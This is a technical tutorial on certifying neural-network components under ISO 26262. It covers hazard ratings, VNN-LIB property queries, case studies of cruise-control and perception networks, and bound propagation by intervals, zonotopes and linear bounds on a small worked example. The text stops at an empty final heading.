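# Verifying neural networks with abstract interpretation and SMT solvers for safety certification under ISO 26262

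## What ISO 26262 asks for and what a verifier can prove

ISO 26262 is the international functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the second, which is still current, in December 2018. Functional safety here means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems. *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018) covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and the safety work runs from the first concept of a function until the vehicle is scrapped.

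Some of these systems now contain neural networks. A training procedure sets a network's parameters from data, so there are no hand-written rules for a reviewer to read line by line. Programs called verifiers can prove statements about a trained network. Many use abstract interpretation, satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solvers, or both. Abstract interpretation uses simple shapes to enclose all the values a network can take, and calculates with those shapes. SMT solvers decide whether a set of arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Either technique can prove that the output stays within a limit for every input in a stated region. The value of such a proof under ISO 26262 depends on where in the standard's process it is used.

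### From a hazard to a line of software requirements

Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a set speed and keeps a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead by adjusting the car's acceleration. ISO 26262 work starts with an item definition, which describes what the function does at the level of the whole vehicle without committing to particular hardware or code. Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways the function could misbehave, often using guidewords such as "more function than intended", and work out how each would affect people in a given driving situation. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (Varadarajan, Oosthoek and colleagues, 2016) does this for an ordinary cruise control without gap-keeping. Its list of risks begins with accidents due to unintended acceleration.

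Each pairing of a hazard with a driving situation then gets three ratings. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, reproduce the classes:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | no injuries | light or moderate injuries | severe injuries, survival probable | survival uncertain, or death | – |
| Exposure (E) | incredible | very low probability | low probability | medium probability | high probability |
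| Controllability (C) | controllable in general | simply controllable | normally controllable | difficult or impossible to control | – |

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the development must be. The standard uses a matrix for this, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives a rule that is easier to remember, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum, or a zero for any rating, means "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good engineering practice is enough.

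Suppose excess acceleration in town could kill a pedestrian (S3), the car spends part of nearly every trip in town (E4), and between 90 and 99% of drivers would brake in time (C2). The class numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. Varadarajan and colleagues also rated unintended acceleration ASIL C, under the first edition. Becker and colleagues applied the second edition to a 40-foot city bus and gave the same rating to "excessive vehicle propulsion" from adaptive cruise control, because the bus could hit a pedestrian or cyclist at more than 30 mph. For passenger cars, they cite industry guidance of ASIL B to C.

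These ratings depend heavily on judgement. The same excess propulsion was rated only ASIL A in the bus's parking function, where speeds are low. Varadarajan and colleagues attributed their ASIL C rating mostly to high exposure and warned against needlessly high ratings, which make testing and development more expensive. Becker and colleagues describe the opposite temptation, which is to lower the ASIL by defining driving situations so narrowly that each becomes rare. Most carmakers do not publish their ratings, for competitive and liability reasons, so outsiders have few ratings to compare. ASIL C is a reasonable working assumption for the cruise control here.

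The engineers derive a safety goal, the top-level safety requirement, from the hazard. Varadarajan and colleagues wrote theirs as a ban on sending excess power to the wheels where it would cause unintended acceleration. They paired it with a safe state, "disengaged", in which the driver controls the throttle again. The team then refines the goal into functional requirements, technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among its parents. One such chain might end with the requirement that the acceleration demand sent by the software to the drivetrain shall never exceed 2.5 m/s². This requirement carries ASIL C because the safety goal does. The 2.5 figure is made up for the example, and a real project would derive it from an analysis of how much unwanted acceleration a driver can still correct.

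### The V model and the safety case

The step-by-step refinement forms the left arm of the V model, with the code at the bottom. Going up the right arm, the team checks each software unit, then the integrated software, then the system against the requirements at the same level on the left. Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, has tables of methods for each step, graded by ASIL.

Hardware fails at random, at a rate engineers can estimate. Software errors, as Schildbach explains, are usually systematic, caused by a wrong requirement or a bug that is there from the first day. Testing cannot cover everything, and redundancy helps less than one would hope because independent teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. The standard therefore relies on rigorous development methods.

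A trained network fits badly into this scheme. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) names two obstacles. The first is the lack of a specification, since nobody can fully write down what counts as a pedestrian. The cruise control avoids this obstacle, at least for the limit of 2.5 m/s², which is an exact requirement. The second is that people cannot interpret the trained parameters, which rules out inspections and walkthroughs and makes other analyses harder to interpret. Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of the standard's software methods still apply under each obstacle, giving highly recommended methods double weight. For a component with a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A mathematical proof about the network could help fill this gap in verification.

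All the evidence goes into the safety case, the documented argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. This argument leads from the hazards through the safety goals and requirements to the results of verification and testing. It must also include reasons to think the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. A proof about a network's output is one item in the safety case, where it serves as evidence for one software requirement.

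### What "certification" means

ISO 26262 uses the term "confirmation measure" for what engineers and suppliers call "certification", and it distinguishes three kinds. A confirmation review checks whether a document or other work product gives sufficient and convincing evidence, an audit examines the process, and an assessment examines whether the system achieves the standard's objectives.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, describes how reviewers, auditors and a safety assessor share the judgement in practice. Project members other than the author review each work product. Auditors, often from the quality department, check that the company follows its processes. Then a safety assessor, whose independence from the development team has to match the ASIL, judges whether the team has achieved functional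 safety. The assessor relies on the earlier reviews and audits and should recommend acceptance only if convinced that the project meets every objective. There is no established qualification for assessors, and carmakers do not expect assessing companies to hold an accreditation, so the industry relies on experience and reputation. A verifier's proof therefore has to convince an individual assessor, who may never have seen one before.

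ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. It issues no certificates itself and points out that no company can be "certified by ISO". TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection companies that offer certification, ends its ISO 26262 assessment with a report and can add a certificate if the result is a pass. Such certificates are narrow in scope, and one that TÜV NORD issued to the parts supplier HELLA applies only to the named firm and the specified product.

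Compliance with ISO 26262 is not a legal condition for putting a car on the road, since vehicle type approval does not depend on it, as ZVEI notes. However, most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance, and a manufacturer in a product liability case will want to show that it worked to the state of the art, for which ISO 26262 is the accepted minimum. Only a judge could decide whether the standard was necessary in a given case, but ZVEI advises assuming that it was.

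The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 currently applies. Part 7 of the third edition is a working draft, and the consultancy Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2028.

### Hazards without a fault, and the standard for AI

A cruise control can be dangerous even when it works as its designers intended, for instance when the radar fails to detect a motorcycle in heavy rain. ISO (2022) published ISO 21448 for such cases. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These arise when the specification is incomplete or when part of the system performs too poorly under certain conditions. ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, from simple driver assistance to full automation, and leaves faults to ISO 26262. The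 first edition of ISO 26262 explicitly excluded nominal performance and listed adaptive cruise control as an example. ISO deleted that sentence in 2018, as the marked-up version of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) shows, but the deletion did not bring performance limits into scope. ISO 21448 still describes ISO 26262 as assuming that the intended functionality is safe. With a trained network, it is hard to separate faults from performance limits. If the network commands 3 m/s² when the limit is 2.5, the error could be classed as a systematic software fault or as a performance insufficiency. ISO concedes that the first reading is possible, but assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

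ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles, which ranks below a full international standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance but needs no awareness of traffic. Hazard and risk analysis remain in the two older standards, so the cruise control's ASIL C and its safety goal carry over unchanged. ISO judged AI applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on process or product, so the document concentrates on principles for building a project's own safety argument. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) marks it "to be revised", and the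 German standards institute, DIN, lists a companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, on which work began in June 2026.

### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, with no loops. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer's output is ReLU(Wh + b), where h is the list of numbers coming into the layer, W is its table of weights and b is its list of constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. After training, W and b are fixed, so the whole network is a single function f from inputs to outputs, made of linear pieces that meet where some neuron's sum crosses zero.

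A property is a statement of the form "for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) satisfies this condition". The region is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each component of x. A counterexample is a concrete x in the region for which the condition fails, and one is enough to refute the property.

A verifier tries to prove or refute that a network has a given property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it accepts. An incomplete verifier sometimes stops without an answer or raises an alarm about a property that holds. Soundness matters much more for a safety argument, because an unsound verifier can put a false statement into the safety case, while an incomplete one takes extra time because somebody has to investigate the alarm or try another tool.

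Soundness is always relative to a description of what the network computes. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that even complete methods for neural networks typically guarantee soundness only for exact real arithmetic, whereas a car's computer rounds its results. They want such limits stated openly for every verification tool. Unless a verifier's makers have shown more, its proofs apply only to the idealised network.

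### A proof over a region and a test at a point

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows the difference. It has two inputs, both scaled to lie between -1 and 1. The first, x1, is the gap error, positive when the gap to the vehicle ahead is larger than the driver chose. The second, x2, is the relative speed, positive when the vehicle ahead is pulling away. Two hidden neurons compute the sums

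z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 - x2

and the output is

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2),

an acceleration demand in m/s². The output is never negative, so braking has to come from some other part of the system. No engineer would ship this controller, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. The software requirement from above becomes a property: for every x1 and x2 in [-1, 1], y ≤ 2.5.

A tester might start with both inputs at zero, which makes z1, z2 and y zero. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 (a large gap, equal speeds), z1 and z2 are both 1 and y = 2. With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = -0.5, z1 is 0, z2 is 1 and y = 1. All three tests pass, and the smallest margin is 0.5 m/s².

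If we add a third hidden neuron with the sum z3 = x1 + x2 - 1, and add ReLU(z3) to the output, the outputs at the three tested points are still 0, 2 and 1, because z3 is -1, 0 and -1 there. But at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, the changed network gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which breaks the requirement. The two networks give the same results on all three tests, so these tests don't show whether the original is safe elsewhere in the box. More tests would leave less room for such a violation but could not rule it out.

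Testing the corners of the box would have been enough for the original network. Its output is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, which is convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. The corner tests are conclusive only because this short proof covers the whole region. A network with negative output weights or more layers can reach its maximum anywhere inside the box.

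The other option is to test every possible input, but whether this is feasible depends on the number format. There are about 2.1 billion single-precision floating-point numbers between -1 and 1, so a network with two inputs in that range has roughly 4.5 × 10^18 possible input pairs. At a billion evaluations a second, one machine would need more than 140 years to test them. If the inputs are 8-bit integers, there are only 65,536 pairs, and a laptop can test them almost instantly. Exhaustive testing is then as conclusive as a proof, with the advantage that it can run the vehicle's own code on the vehicle's own processor, so it also covers rounding. With a few more inputs, it becomes impractical even at 8 bits.

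A proof over the region is also only as useful as the property it proves. At x1 = 0 and x2 = -1, the gap is exactly right and the vehicle ahead is slower by the largest amount on the scale. Then z1 = -1, z2 = 1 and y = 1, so the controller speeds up towards a slower vehicle. This acceleration is within the limit of 2.5 m/s², so a correct proof of y ≤ 2.5 would not prevent it. Ruling it out takes a second property, for example that y must be 0 whenever x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ -0.5. The point just calculated is a counterexample to that property.

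## Turning a safety requirement into a property that can be checked

The small network's property, y ≤ 2.5 for every x1 and x2 in [-1, 1], depends on facts about the surrounding code that somebody has to check before running a verifier.

### From the requirement to a region and a condition

The network receives scaled numbers, while the requirement is in physical units. Suppose x2 = 1 stands for a vehicle ahead that is 20 m/s faster. A car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s then produces x2 = -1.5, which is outside the box. If the scaling code clips this value to -1, the property covers it. Otherwise the proof leaves out one of the most dangerous situations on a motorway. Similarly, if later code adds up to 0.3 m/s² to the output y to compensate for hills, the limit on y has to be 2.2.

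*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) calls this mismatch the embedding gap and splits the argument for bridging it into three steps. The first shows that the network has the property. The second shows that any network with that property, combined with the scaling code, meets the requirement in physical units. The third shows that the complete program then meets its own requirement. A neural network verifier handles only the first step, but the scaling code is normally hand-written, so reviewers can check the second step by reading the code.

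The number in the condition needs a derivation too. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, give one for a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. The car must stay in its lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. At speed v, with wheelbase L, a constant steering error of Δδ radians moves the car sideways by about

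v²T²Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds. With v = 8.94 m/s (20 mph), L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees, uses up the whole margin. The softest of these numbers is T, the time for which an error persists, because Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to simulated laps in which the car began to leave its lane. With T = 1.5 s the tolerance would be half as large again. A real safety case would have to justify T separately.

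### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the property from a second file in VNN-LIB, the query language of the field's annual competition. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the cruise control's property looks like this, below an opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network cruise
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

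(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1]  1.0))
(assert (>  Y[0,0]  2.5))
```

X[0,0] is x1, X[0,1] is x2 and Y[0,0] is y. The first four assertions describe the box. The last one negates the requirement, so the file describes a violation, which is an input in the box with a demand above 2.5. If the verifier returns "satisfiable", such an input exists and is a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", there is no such input, which proves the property.

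The writer has to do this negation by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose the demand must stay between -3 and 1. A violation is a demand below -3 or above 1, so the two conditions belong in one assertion, joined by "or". If each has its own assertion, as the input limits do, the solver searches for a number that is both below -3 and above 1. No such number exists, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" for every network, and a false proof enters the safety case even though the verifier is sound. Mistyped input limits that leave the box empty have the same effect. A quick safeguard is to rerun the file with a limit that a test result is known to violate. The small network gives y = 2 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, so with 1.5 in place of 2.5 the answer must be "satisfiable".

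*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers ended up with incompatible variants of the format. Version 2.0 has a grammar and a formal semantics, which defines exactly what mathematical problem each file represents. Queries can now involve several networks, several inputs and outputs per network, and hidden layers. The release also includes ready-made parsers and a standard command line for calling verifiers.

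For a safety case, the most useful change is probably the type declaration. The word "real" in the file above explicitly allows the verifier to calculate with exact real numbers, even though the result may not hold for the rounded arithmetic in the car. A type such as float32 requires the result to hold for that number format. Version 1.0 had no way to specify this, so an assessor could not tell from the query which of the two the engineer wanted. A remaining weakness is that ONNX has no formal semantics of its own. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a safety-related subset, and Roy and colleagues knew of no release date in 2026.

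Queries can also get too long for reviewers to read carefully. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for small images that takes one line to write in mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0. Higher-level languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle let engineers write the short version and generate the query from it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses Vehicle for a car controller and exports the property to a theorem prover, a program for building machine-checked proofs.

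### Four kinds of property

Output limits such as y ≤ 2.5 suit any function that commands an actuator, whether it sets acceleration, steering angle or brake pressure. The usual mistake is to choose an input region too narrow for real operation, as with the unclipped closing speed. This is dangerous because the verifier reports a proof with no sign that inputs are missing. A region that is too wide does less harm, since a proof over it still covers all the real inputs, but it can cause false alarms. For example, if a yes-or-no signal is coded as 0 or 1 and the region allows everything in between, the verifier may return a meaningless counterexample at 0.97.

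A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output, or never raises it. This property suits emergency braking, where a shorter distance to an obstacle should never reduce the braking demand, all else being equal. In the small network, y never falls as x1 grows, because x1 enters both sums with a plus sign, but y is not monotone in x2. With x1 = 0, the demand is 1 at x2 = -1 and 0 at x2 = 0, so the car accelerates less when the vehicle ahead is faster. This is the defect found earlier, when the controller sped up towards a slower vehicle, and the monotonicity check finds it without anyone choosing a threshold.

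A monotonicity query compares two runs of the same network. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this with two network declarations linked by the keyword "equal-to". Before version 2.0, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. A monotonicity proof can be misleading when inputs cannot vary independently. If a braking network receives distance, closing speed and time to collision, no real obstacle can get nearer while the other two stay the same. A proof that holds those two fixed therefore doesn't cover any way a real obstacle can approach.

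If-then rules restrict the output only under a stated condition, for example "if the vehicle ahead is too close, do not accelerate". They suit cruise control and lane changes. Mistakes tend to occur in the "if" part, where a wrong formula can look plausible.

Local robustness requires that, for every x′ within a distance ε of a given input x, the output f(x′) is within δ of f(x), or the decision stays the same. This suits road-sign recognition, because a little sensor noise should not make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit. Engineers can forget to check that the network reads x correctly. If it misreads the sign in x, a proof that the decision stays the same guarantees that it also misreads every image within ε of x.

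### A cruise control with three inputs

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues studied a more realistic cruise control in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. They trained networks to copy a conventional control function, using a million random samples for each combination of settings. The networks take the car's own speed (0 to 50 m/s), the relative speed of the vehicle ahead (-50 to 50 m/s) and the distance to it (0 to 150 m), and output an acceleration. The published results are for a time gap of 1.5 seconds and an extra margin of 5 m, so the safe distance in metres is 1.5 times the car's own speed in m/s, plus 5.

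They checked three properties. OutBounds requires an acceleration between -3 and 1 m/s² over the whole region. Near0 forbids positive acceleration when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and Far0 forbids braking when it is longer. Near0 and Far0 also have a tolerance ε, a band around the safe distance in which they require nothing. The team's own tool, NEVER2, encloses the network's possible values in flat-sided shapes. It has faster, incomplete modes and a complete one. The complete mode gave these answers, with the networks named by the sizes of their hidden layers:

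| Property | 20, 10 | 50, 40 | 20, 20, 20, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutBounds | true | true | true |
| Near0, ε = 0 | false | false | false |
| Far0, ε = 0 | false | false | false |
| Near0, ε = 20 m | false | false | true |
| Far0, ε = 20 m | true | false | false |

No run took more than a minute of processor time. Demarchi and colleagues regard the outcome as positive because the tool could answer such questions quickly. But the results mostly count against these networks, because ten of the twelve checks on the distance rules failed, although the output limit held everywhere.

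Even that reading holds only if the formulas are right. The study's text defines the safe distance by the car's own speed, but the printed conditions for Near0 and Far0 use the relative speed. If a car follows another and both travel at 30 m/s, the safe distance is 1.5 × 30 + 5 = 50 m. The printed formula gives 1.5 × 0 + 5 = 5 m, so Far0 would forbid braking at a gap of 6 m. When the car closes in at 20 m/s, the formula gives -25 m, and Far0 forbids braking at any distance. If the tool checked the formula as printed, some of the "false" answers for Far0 may come from networks that braked correctly, and the single "true" belongs to a network that never brakes when closing in at 20 m/s. The mismatch may only be a misprint, but the table of results doesn't show which formula the tool checked, so a reviewer needs the query itself and a few worked examples.

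The 20 m tolerance also means that Near0 requires nothing at speeds below 10 m/s (36 km/h), where the intended formula gives a safe distance of less than 20 m. This excludes much of town traffic, the setting that gave the small cruise control its ASIL C. The region also contains impossible inputs. At an own speed of 0 and a relative speed of -50 m/s, the vehicle ahead is reversing at 180 km/h, so a counterexample there would be useless.

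### Properties from written driving requirements

In *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers*, Bachiri (2025) started from requirements in ordinary language. The controller is a network trained in a highway simulator. It receives the positions and speeds of its own car and four others, and it scores five actions, including "slower". One requirement is that the car shall decelerate smoothly in the middle lane when three vehicles surround it, the one in front is at least 20 m away, and all relative speeds stay between -2 and 2 m/s for at least five time steps.

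To set numerical ranges, Bachiri ran the trained network in the simulator and used the values recorded at five successive moments that fitted the requirement. The output condition is that "slower" gets the highest score. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, proved the property, but the proof covers far less than the requirement. The requirement applies at distances of "at least 20 m", whereas the proof covers only 33 to 39 m and so excludes a vehicle 25 m ahead. The proof also restricts the relative speed of the vehicle in front to between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s. Because the property concerns a single moment, it omits "smoothly" and the five time steps.

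A bigger problem for ISO 26262 is that Bachiri wrote the requirements after watching the trained network drive, because the simulator came without written ones. If a proof fails, the method is to reword the requirement. This is a reasonable way to document what a network does, but it cannot show that the behaviour is safe, because a network that brakes too late would be given a requirement to brake late. Under ISO 26262, the requirement comes from the hazard, and the network has to change when a proof fails.

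### Why perception resists this step

All these inputs have a physical meaning, but a camera delivers an array of pixel values, and the requirement is about pedestrians. Spanfelner and colleagues argued that functions that perceive their surroundings may be impossible to specify completely, although ISO 26262 assumes complete requirements and many of its verification methods depend on them. Salay and Czarnecki show how attempts to specify a pedestrian fail. Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in a standing posture are enough to make something a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair. Practically every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but so is a litter bin.

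Formal logic does not help much in defining a pedestrian. An engineer can write "there is a leg, a second leg, a torso and a head, all connected", but a verifier also needs a definition of which pixel arrays show a leg, and that is as hard to write as a definition of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The training images cannot serve as the specification either, because they are a finite list of examples and a property has to cover every input in a region. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) adds that if we could write down what a correct answer is, we would probably not need a neural network.

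### What engineers verify instead

The most common substitute for a safety requirement is local robustness around stored images, where each pixel can change by up to ε. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried this on a small robot that follows a toy road. Their network finds the centre of the track in images of 112 by 112 pixels. For one test image, with pixel changes of at most 0.001 on the normalised scale, the computed bounds placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107. At 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image. Adding the robustness condition to the training objective did not narrow the bounds, and at 0.001 they were slightly wider. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, though a loose calculation of the bounds would give the same numbers.

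Tighter bounds would still have covered only the neighbourhood of the 385 images in their collection, and they note that there are no real guarantees for unseen data. Making ε larger does not solve this because, as Ghalan and colleagues observe, a pixel ball large enough to contain the night-time version of a daytime image also contains images that no camera could produce.

Image effects are a more realistic choice. The property then covers one scene under every strength of fog, darkness or haze, with a single number s for the strength. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard optical formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulated fog. They therefore rendered each camera position twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, and blended the two images:

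x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog - x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

They did the same for night and low sun. For each of two simulated roads, they trained one network on clear weather alone and one on all four conditions. They then bounded the average steering deviation along the route and compared the bound with the 0.84-degree tolerance. On the highway, all six results for fog, night and low sun agreed with test drives. On an urban arterial road, only four of six did. In the other two cases, the same network drove safely in fog and at night but could not be proved safe, because the property let the strength of the fog or darkness change freely from one camera position to the next, which is harsher than any drive in the simulator.

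On the arterial road, the steering deviation for the network trained only on clear weather was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 at s = 0.41. The car left its lane on every lap in full fog, so the full-fog calculation missed a failure that had occurred in driving. Ghalan and colleagues present the result at s = 0.41 as a failure hidden between the test cases and as the reason the car left its lane, but it does not explain what happened on laps driven in full fog.

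The method represents fog by blending a clear image with a foggy one, but the blend may not look like thin fog. The results hold only for the recorded camera positions. The method could not handle rain because the simulator renders it with a random element. The property measures how much the steering changes from the network's own output in clear weather, so proving it does not show that the clear-weather steering was right.

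Generative models can cover more varied scenes. Engineers train a second network to turn a few numbers, such as the car's position in the lane and the time of day, into an image. They connect it to the perception network and verify the pair over a set range of each number. Because the inputs now have physical meaning, a requirement such as "the estimated lane position is within 20 cm of the true one" becomes a checkable property. The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, so engineers still have to test whether the real road looks like one of them.

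VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows a property to constrain the values of a hidden layer instead of the input pixels. For example, an engineer might find a group of neurons that respond strongly to pedestrians and prove that whenever their values exceed some threshold, the network's output is "pedestrian". This proof doesn't show that those neurons respond to every pedestrian, which was the difficult part of the original requirement.

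### What a partial specification can rule out

Salay and Czarnecki accept that engineers cannot fully specify what a pedestrian is, and argue for writing the strongest partial specification possible. For example, moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right in the image should not change the classification, and neither should snow on the ground. Each rule applies to an unlimited number of images and excludes a specific class of errors. Besides verification, engineers can use the rules to check training data, guide training, and monitor the network's output while the car is driving.

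Sometimes a simpler but stricter requirement covers the hazard. To avoid a collision, the planning software may only need a signal that an object is ahead. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that it might be possible to specify this requirement completely, in which case a conventionally programmed detector could handle safety. The network would then only refine the car's behaviour, for instance by making it leave more room for people than for parked cars.

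An output limit can be specified without defining a pedestrian. For a network that steers from camera images, the input region can include every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between black and white. A proof that the steering command stays within a limit over that region would rule out excessive steering angles in any scene, recorded or not. A few lines of ordinary code that cap the command would achieve the same with less work, but neither the proof nor the cap would protect a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect.

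## Bounding the output by abstract interpretation

To answer the query for the small cruise control, a verifier has to find how large y can get while x1 and x2 range over [-1, 1]. Abstract interpretation does this by calculating with the whole box of inputs at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the method in 1977 for analysing computer programs. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have since adapted it to neural networks. Networks are easier to analyse than most programs because they have no loops, but they have a great many non-linear steps, and the shapes that work well for enclosing a program's possible values turned out to be too slow or too imprecise for networks.

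### Rules that never lose a value

The analysis uses an abstract domain, which is a family of simple shapes such as boxes. A shape stands for all the points inside it. Each operation in the network, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU, has a rule that turns a shape around the operation's inputs into a shape around its outputs. The rule is sound if it never loses a possible value. Let γ(S) be the set of points in the shape S, f the operation and f# its rule. Soundness then requires

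f(γ(S)) ⊆ γ(f#(S)) for every shape S.

The output shape may contain extra points that the operation never produces, but it must not leave any real one out.

If each layer's rule is sound, the final shape contains every output the network can produce from the input region, regardless of the network's depth. Any input x in the region lies in the starting shape S0. Because the first layer's rule is sound, f1(x) lies in S1 = f1#(S0). The second layer's rule then puts its output in S2 = f2#(S1), and the same step repeats up to the last layer. If the whole final shape satisfies the condition on the output, the network has the property.

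The final bound on the output can be loose even if every rule gives the tightest possible shape for its own operation, because extra points that enter at one layer pass through all the later ones.

### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Its rules are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
-[a, b] = [-b, -a]
ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

and a positive weight multiplies both limits. According to Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, which describes a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, each operation needs only about two calculations, one for each limit.

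In the small network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2 both get the interval [-2, 2]. Each ReLU turns this into [0, 2], so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 4.

The true maximum is 2. When x1 = 1, the sums are 1 + x2 and 1 - x2. Neither is negative, so y = 2 whatever x2 is, and smaller values of x1 never give a larger y. To reach 4, both sums would have to be 2, but z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = -1. The intervals lose precision in the first layer because they don't record that z1 and z2 depend on the same x2.

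### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep this link. They describe each neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols e1, e2 and so on, each of which can take any value from -1 to 1. Several neurons can share a symbol. With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the two sums are

z1 = e1 + e2
z2 = e1 - e2

and nothing is lost so far.

The rule for ReLU depends on the range [l, u] of the sum. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, the result is 0. The difficult case is an unstable neuron, whose sum can be negative or positive within the input region. The graph of ReLU then has a bend, which a zonotope cannot follow. A common rule replaces ReLU(z) with a sloped band around the graph:

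a·z + b/2 + (b/2)·e_new, where a = u/(u - l) and b = -u·l/(u - l).

The new symbol e_new covers the width of the band. For l = -2 and u = 2, a is 0.5 and b is 1, so the two ReLUs become

0.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5 + 0.5e3
0.5e1 - 0.5e2 + 0.5 + 0.5e4.

Their sum is 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4, which ranges from -1 to 3. The e2 terms cancel, which lowers the upper limit from 4 to 3. All the remaining error comes from the band. For example, at z = 0 the band allows values up to 1, although ReLU(0) is 0. At z = -2 it allows values down to -1, so the lower limit on y is worse than the one from intervals.

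### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN are names for nearly the same domain, which two research groups developed separately. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in earlier neurons, together with plain numerical limits. Weighted sums are again exact. For an unstable neuron, the upper bound is the straight line

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

which touches the graph of ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower bound is either 0 or z, and DeepPoly picks the one that leaves less area between the two lines. On [-2, 2] the upper bound is 0.5z + 1, and the two choices of lower bound leave the same area, so 0 will do.

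To bound y, the verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron by its bound until only inputs are left:

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
≤ 0.5z1 + 1 + 0.5z2 + 1
= 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 - x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3.

This back-substitution takes up most of the method's computation. For each neuron, the computation grows with the square of the layer width and linearly with the number of layers. Back-substitution also makes the bounds precise. Without it, the numerical limits of 2 for each ReLU would give a bound of 4 again.

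The remaining gap comes from the straight lines. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both sums are 1, and the line gives 1.5 for each ReLU instead of 1. These two errors of 0.5 add up to the difference between 3 and the true maximum of 2. The cruise control's limit of 2.5 lies in that gap, so the requirement is true but none of the three domains proves it.

### Phrasing the final check

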